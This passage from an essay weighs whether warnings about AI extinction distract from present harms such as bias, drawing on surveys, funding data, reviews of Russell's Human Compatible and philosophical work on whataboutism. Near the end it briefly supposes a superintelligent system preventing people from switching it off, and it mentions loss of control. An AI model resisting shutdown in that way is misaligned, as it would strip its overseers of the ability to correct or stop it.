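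A smaller experiment by Friedrich in 2023 had a similar result. It surveyed 82 people, described as students in the abstract on the website of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Those who first answered questions about AI safety, which concerns loss of control over very capable systems, gave more support to policies against AI bias (standardised effect 0.23). Asking about bias first had no significant effect on support for safety. Concern about the two subjects was positively correlated (0.28). With so few students, a different sample could easily have given a different result.

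Erich Grunewald looked for signs of distraction outside surveys, and Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues both rely on his work. In December 2023 he compared several indicators from before and after that spring's surge in publicity about extinction. Google searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation, and several prominent critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

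These figures make a collapse in attention to present harms implausible. But ChatGPT had made all AI topics more prominent, so present harms might have gained even more attention without the talk of extinction. Grunewald tried to separate the effect of that talk from the effect of ChatGPT with a statistical model of search data. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero, though he estimated a slight negative effect on searches for "AI ethics" and a larger one on searches for "copyright". He described the model as weak evidence, and disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the side worried about extinction.

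He also found one indicator that favoured the critics. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers. That may explain the agenda, but ministers still spent most of those sessions on global dangers.

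None of this work measures how legislators divide their time, or whether research money for present harms would have been greater if existential risk had received less. More recent research does not measure these things either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from AI ethics with 1,780 from AI safety. These totals don't show the relative size of the fields, because the ethics papers came from two conferences and most of the safety papers came from a chosen list of laboratories and researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. When researchers in both fields want the same rule, attention to either field could help both.

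*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, describes the question as still contested. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### The same charge in reverse

People worried about extinction could equally say that talk of bias distracts from the greater danger. In BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on a medical ethics blog, a critic parodies that argument: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" This is relative privation with the roles reversed, and it would be whataboutery if somebody used it to answer a complaint about a biased system.

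Häggström looked for real examples of either side telling the other to be quiet. He found that such calls came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp", though he had expected them from both sides. On the safety side he found little beyond an occasional snide remark. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, answered critics of its letter by acknowledging discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power as harms of AI. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in *Time*, argued that taking extinction seriously was no reason to stop discussing present harms.

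Häggström says his "true heart" is mostly on the safety side. His finding also rests on his reading and conversations, not a systematic count of statements. Even if he is right about the pattern, it may partly reflect who had the public's attention. In 2023 the people warning about extinction had famous signatories and front-page coverage, so they had little need to ask anyone to talk less about other concerns.

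They did sometimes rank the two concerns. Hinton said that being replaced by more intelligent machines was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added that bias and discrimination were happening now and that people needed to confront them urgently. Häggström accuses Gebru and her co-author Émile Torres of quoting only the ranking in a 2024 paper. Hinton's full statement does not dismiss present harms, but his ranking could still affect how a funder divides a fixed budget, which is what proponents of the crowding-out claim fear.

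Häggström also suggests that some of his opponents in AI ethics see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He calls this speculation. Like the claim that companies talk about extinction to escape regulation, it might explain why people hold a view, but it gives no reason to think the view is wrong.

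## When does the label dismiss a fair objection?

Kanta Dihal made a version of the distraction argument against *Human Compatible* within months of its publication. Dihal, who was leading a Cambridge project on how people imagine intelligent machines, reviewed the book for the magazine Physics Today in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020). She praised Russell's explanations of AI but complained that too many people write about superintelligence "rather than more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice". She wanted Russell to ask whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when existing AI already threatens privacy, physical safety and, through its electricity use, the climate. She also rated the risk from superintelligence in our children's lifetime as significantly lower than the risk that they will be "rubbing sticks together for fire" after a climate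 catastrophe or a world war.

Chapter 6 of the book ends with a joke by Scott Alexander, in which sceptics and believers both turn out to want "a couple of bright people" to start work on the problem of superintelligence, without any panic or ban. Dihal agrees, but she "thinks the emphasis should fall on 'a few'". Her claim is about how people should divide limited attention, researchers and money. Somebody could accept everything Russell writes about machines with faulty objectives and still think that fifty researchers are enough, and more arguments that superintelligence is dangerous would not change that person's mind about the number.

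Russell could point to chapter 4, "Misuses of AI", which covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and the loss of jobs. It is longer than either of the next two chapters, which cover the dangers of superintelligence, and Dihal herself calls his treatment of present-day ethics "commendable". He has also campaigned against autonomous weapons and instigated *Slaughterbots*, a widely viewed 2017 video about them. This shows that he takes present harms seriously, but it doesn't show how he would split a budget.

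Russell has a better reply in chapter 1 of *Human Compatible*, where he describes the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which were designed to maximise clicks. They can do that by showing people what they already like, but also by making people's views more extreme, because users with more extreme views click more predictably. Russell blames the results for serious damage to democracy, and he expects a superintelligent system to go wrong for the same reason, a faulty objective. If he is right, research on systems that treat human preferences as uncertain would help with both problems. But it would do nothing about the electricity that servers use, or about a police force whose face-recognition software works as the police intend.

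Russell could also defend an early start. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he imagines that astronomers have found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing, because nobody knows how long that would take. The example rebuts the view that a distant problem can wait, but it doesn't show how many researchers to hire now.

The book contains one ranking that includes climate change, from a talk Russell gave at a London art gallery in 2013. He listed five candidates for the "biggest event in the future of humanity". One was that everybody dies, perhaps from an asteroid, a climate catastrophe or a pandemic. He chose superintelligent AI, because it would help people avoid physical catastrophes and achieve eternal life. This ranks events by importance, and it rests on AI's benefits as much as its dangers, so it doesn't settle Dihal's question about attention.

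### Philosophers who defend "what about"

Some philosophers think people are too quick to call these replies fallacies. Barceló Aspeitia (2020), in *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency*, discusses a scene from the television series *The Good Wife*. A wedding planner says her religion forbids her to work for a gay couple. Under questioning, she admits that Jesus condemned divorce several times but never condemned homosexuality, and that in the past year she has planned two weddings where someone was remarrying.

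The lawyer suspects that religion is not the planner's real reason, though the lawyer seems to be accusing her of inconsistency. If she promised to turn away divorced people from now on, she would be consistent, but the lawyer still wouldn't be satisfied. Barceló Aspeitia thinks such a question is legitimate when there are good grounds for suspecting hidden reasons, and that a suspicion needs less evidence than a belief. He keeps the word "whataboutism" for cases where nobody has such grounds.

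The same thing can happen in arguments about AI. Suppose the head of an AI company calls for strict rules on superintelligence while lobbying against rules on the biased hiring software it sells. "What about your hiring software?" is then a good question, because the executive may want something other than safety. It would be a poor question for Russell, who has spent years on present misuses. In both cases the answer affects how far people should trust the speaker, not whether the warning is true. Justice Everywhere's *‘Whataboutism’ about justice* similarly separates replies that mainly attack the speaker's character, which it calls "agential whataboutism", from objections to inconsistent reasons.

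In *Whataboutisms*, Bowell (2023) collects good and bad examples of whataboutery. A boy whose father tells him to tidy his room objects that his brother's room is just as messy. He may have a fair complaint about his father, but his own room still needs tidying. In a better example, the journalist Owen Jones asked early in the Covid-19 pandemic why governments did not treat climate change with the same urgency. The virus had then killed just over 3,000 people, while air pollution was killing seven million a year. Jones did not want governments to ignore the virus, but argued that if they could act quickly on one threat, they could act quickly on a graver one.

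Bowell contrasts this with a radio listener who heard that President Trump wanted to ban some vape flavours and texted, "What about guns?" If the listener meant that the government should leave vaping alone until it had dealt with guns, this was a false dilemma, since a government can do both. Bowell suspects the listener only wanted to complain about inaction on guns, which would be more reasonable.

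By this standard, somebody who says "You held a summit on extinction, so hold one on bias" is making a good argument. Dihal wants more attention for other problems but also less for superintelligence, so her argument works only if attention to superintelligence uses up something the other problems need. There is little evidence that it does.

Aikin and Casey, philosophers who specialise in argumentation, say that a reply of this kind can be a complaint that somebody has not weighed all the evidence, rather than an accusation of inconsistency. Etzioni's sentence about gloomy predictions that leave out the benefits fits this description well, but the benefits count as missing evidence only when people are deciding what to do about AI, such as whether to pause it.

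### Who chooses the topic

People also object that the label lets whoever speaks first set the topic and then accuse anyone who raises another matter of changing the subject. This favours people who usually get to speak first, such as politicians, executives and famous scientists.

Russell's story about the Palestinians is an example. He tells it from the point of view of the politician's adviser, who found the question a nuisance. But a public meeting may be a voter's only chance to question a politician in person, and if the politician never gives a speech about the Palestinians, the question will always be off topic. It is relevant to whether the politician is neglecting something voters care about, though not to whether the politician was right about hospitals or taxes that evening. Russell says someone "invariably" asked it, which could mean that campaigners brought the same question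 to every meeting or that the politician never gave a proper answer.

People in the AI debate disagree about who spoke first. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, critics who brought up exploitative companies seemed to be changing the subject. But "Stochastic Parrots" had been published two years earlier, and to someone who starts from that paper, the letter changed the subject.

This objection doesn't excuse every change of topic. If an engineer warns a town council that a dam is about to fail, the councillors should find out whether that is true before they discuss the schools, however badly the schools need money. But if the engineer asks the council to spend its whole budget on the dam, the schools' needs become relevant.

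### Ranking problems

Participants in online forums about AI risk have argued over whether accusations of whataboutism discourage people from setting priorities. Some reject the distraction argument because it would apply to every problem. Climate change would distract from obesity, and obesity from something else, although people can work on more than one. Others reply that money and attention are limited, so people need to compare problems openly. If a government spent billions on rescuing one stranded astronaut, critics who mentioned hospitals would have a point, and the government could not answer them by calling hospitals a different subject.

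The critics of the label are right about the astronaut, but their defence covers only people who compare the problems. A comparison requires some estimate of how likely and how serious each problem is, and the question "What about bias?" doesn't include one.

How AI ranks against air pollution depends heavily on the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. At the rate Owen Jones quotes, air pollution would kill 140 million people in twenty years. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people in the same period. The expected toll is then 800 million deaths, nearly six times as many. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000. The two tolls are equal when the chance is 1.75 percent. Two people who agree on every fact about air pollution could therefore still rank the problems differently because they disagree about AI. Anyone who ranks AI lower has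 taken a position on that probability and should give reasons for it. Dihal calls the risk "significantly lower" without giving reasons.

People who want more money for AI safety have the same duty, and they need to show more than the size of the problem. A city can reduce air pollution with methods that already work, such as replacing old diesel buses. It is much harder to say how much another million dollars of research would reduce the chance of losing control of AI. But an additional researcher may achieve more in a field with only a few researchers than in one with thousands.

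Bias is also hard to compare with extinction because most of the harm it causes is not death. A count of lives lost leaves out an innocent person who spends a night in jail after a faulty face-recognition match. People have to decide how much such injustice matters relative to the chance of a catastrophe, and they can't settle that by collecting more data about AI.

### Four questions to ask

Someone who hears a "what about" reply can ask four questions before calling it whataboutery:

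- Does the reply address whether the original claim is true?
- Do the two matters compete for the same money, time or attention?
- Does the reply compare their sizes?
- Would the person making it act on the other matter?

A reply that addresses whether the claim is true isn't whataboutery, even if it is a bad argument. A reply that raises another problem without addressing the claim can still be a fair objection to a proposal about money or policy, as long as the two problems really compete and the speaker compares them. Whether the speaker would act on the other problem tests only their good faith, since an insincere person may still be right about priorities.

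Zuckerberg's remark about safer cars and better diagnosis doesn't address whether advanced AI is dangerous, so Russell's label fits it as a reply to a warning. The remark could have been relevant to policy, because Musk was calling for regulation at the time, and regulation might have delayed both benefits. But Zuckerberg did not estimate the delay or the number of people it would harm, or compare that harm with the risk from AI. If he had supplied those estimates, he would have had a fair objection to regulation.

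Dihal's review makes a better objection, and it would be a mistake to call it whataboutery. She claims that superintelligence is a smaller risk than war or climate change, which partly addresses how serious the danger is, and she says that attention is scarce. Her own work was on AI and society, so there is no reason to doubt her good faith. Her argument is still weak, because she doesn't support the comparison of risks, and some of her examples compete with superintelligence for attention more plausibly than others. An AI researcher who stops working on superintelligence might take up algorithmic bias, but probably won't become a climate scientist.

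The four questions can't settle whether a bare "What about bias?" is whataboutery, because it is unclear what the speaker is objecting to. If somebody has just explained why a superintelligent system might prevent people from switching it off, the reply is whataboutery. If a minister has announced that the government will spend its whole AI-risk budget on preventing extinction, it is a fair question about that budget. If an executive whose company sells biased software has been talking about extinction, it may express the kind of suspicion that Barceló Aspeitia defends. The listener can ask what the speaker wants people to do about bias, and what they should stop doing to free up the resources.

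The questions also give no clear answer when people disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. Both sides can compare the sizes of the two problems and reach opposite conclusions without either committing whataboutery. To make progress, they would have to discuss how likely people are to lose control of AI. Even then, they may not be able to tell whether the two causes compete for money.
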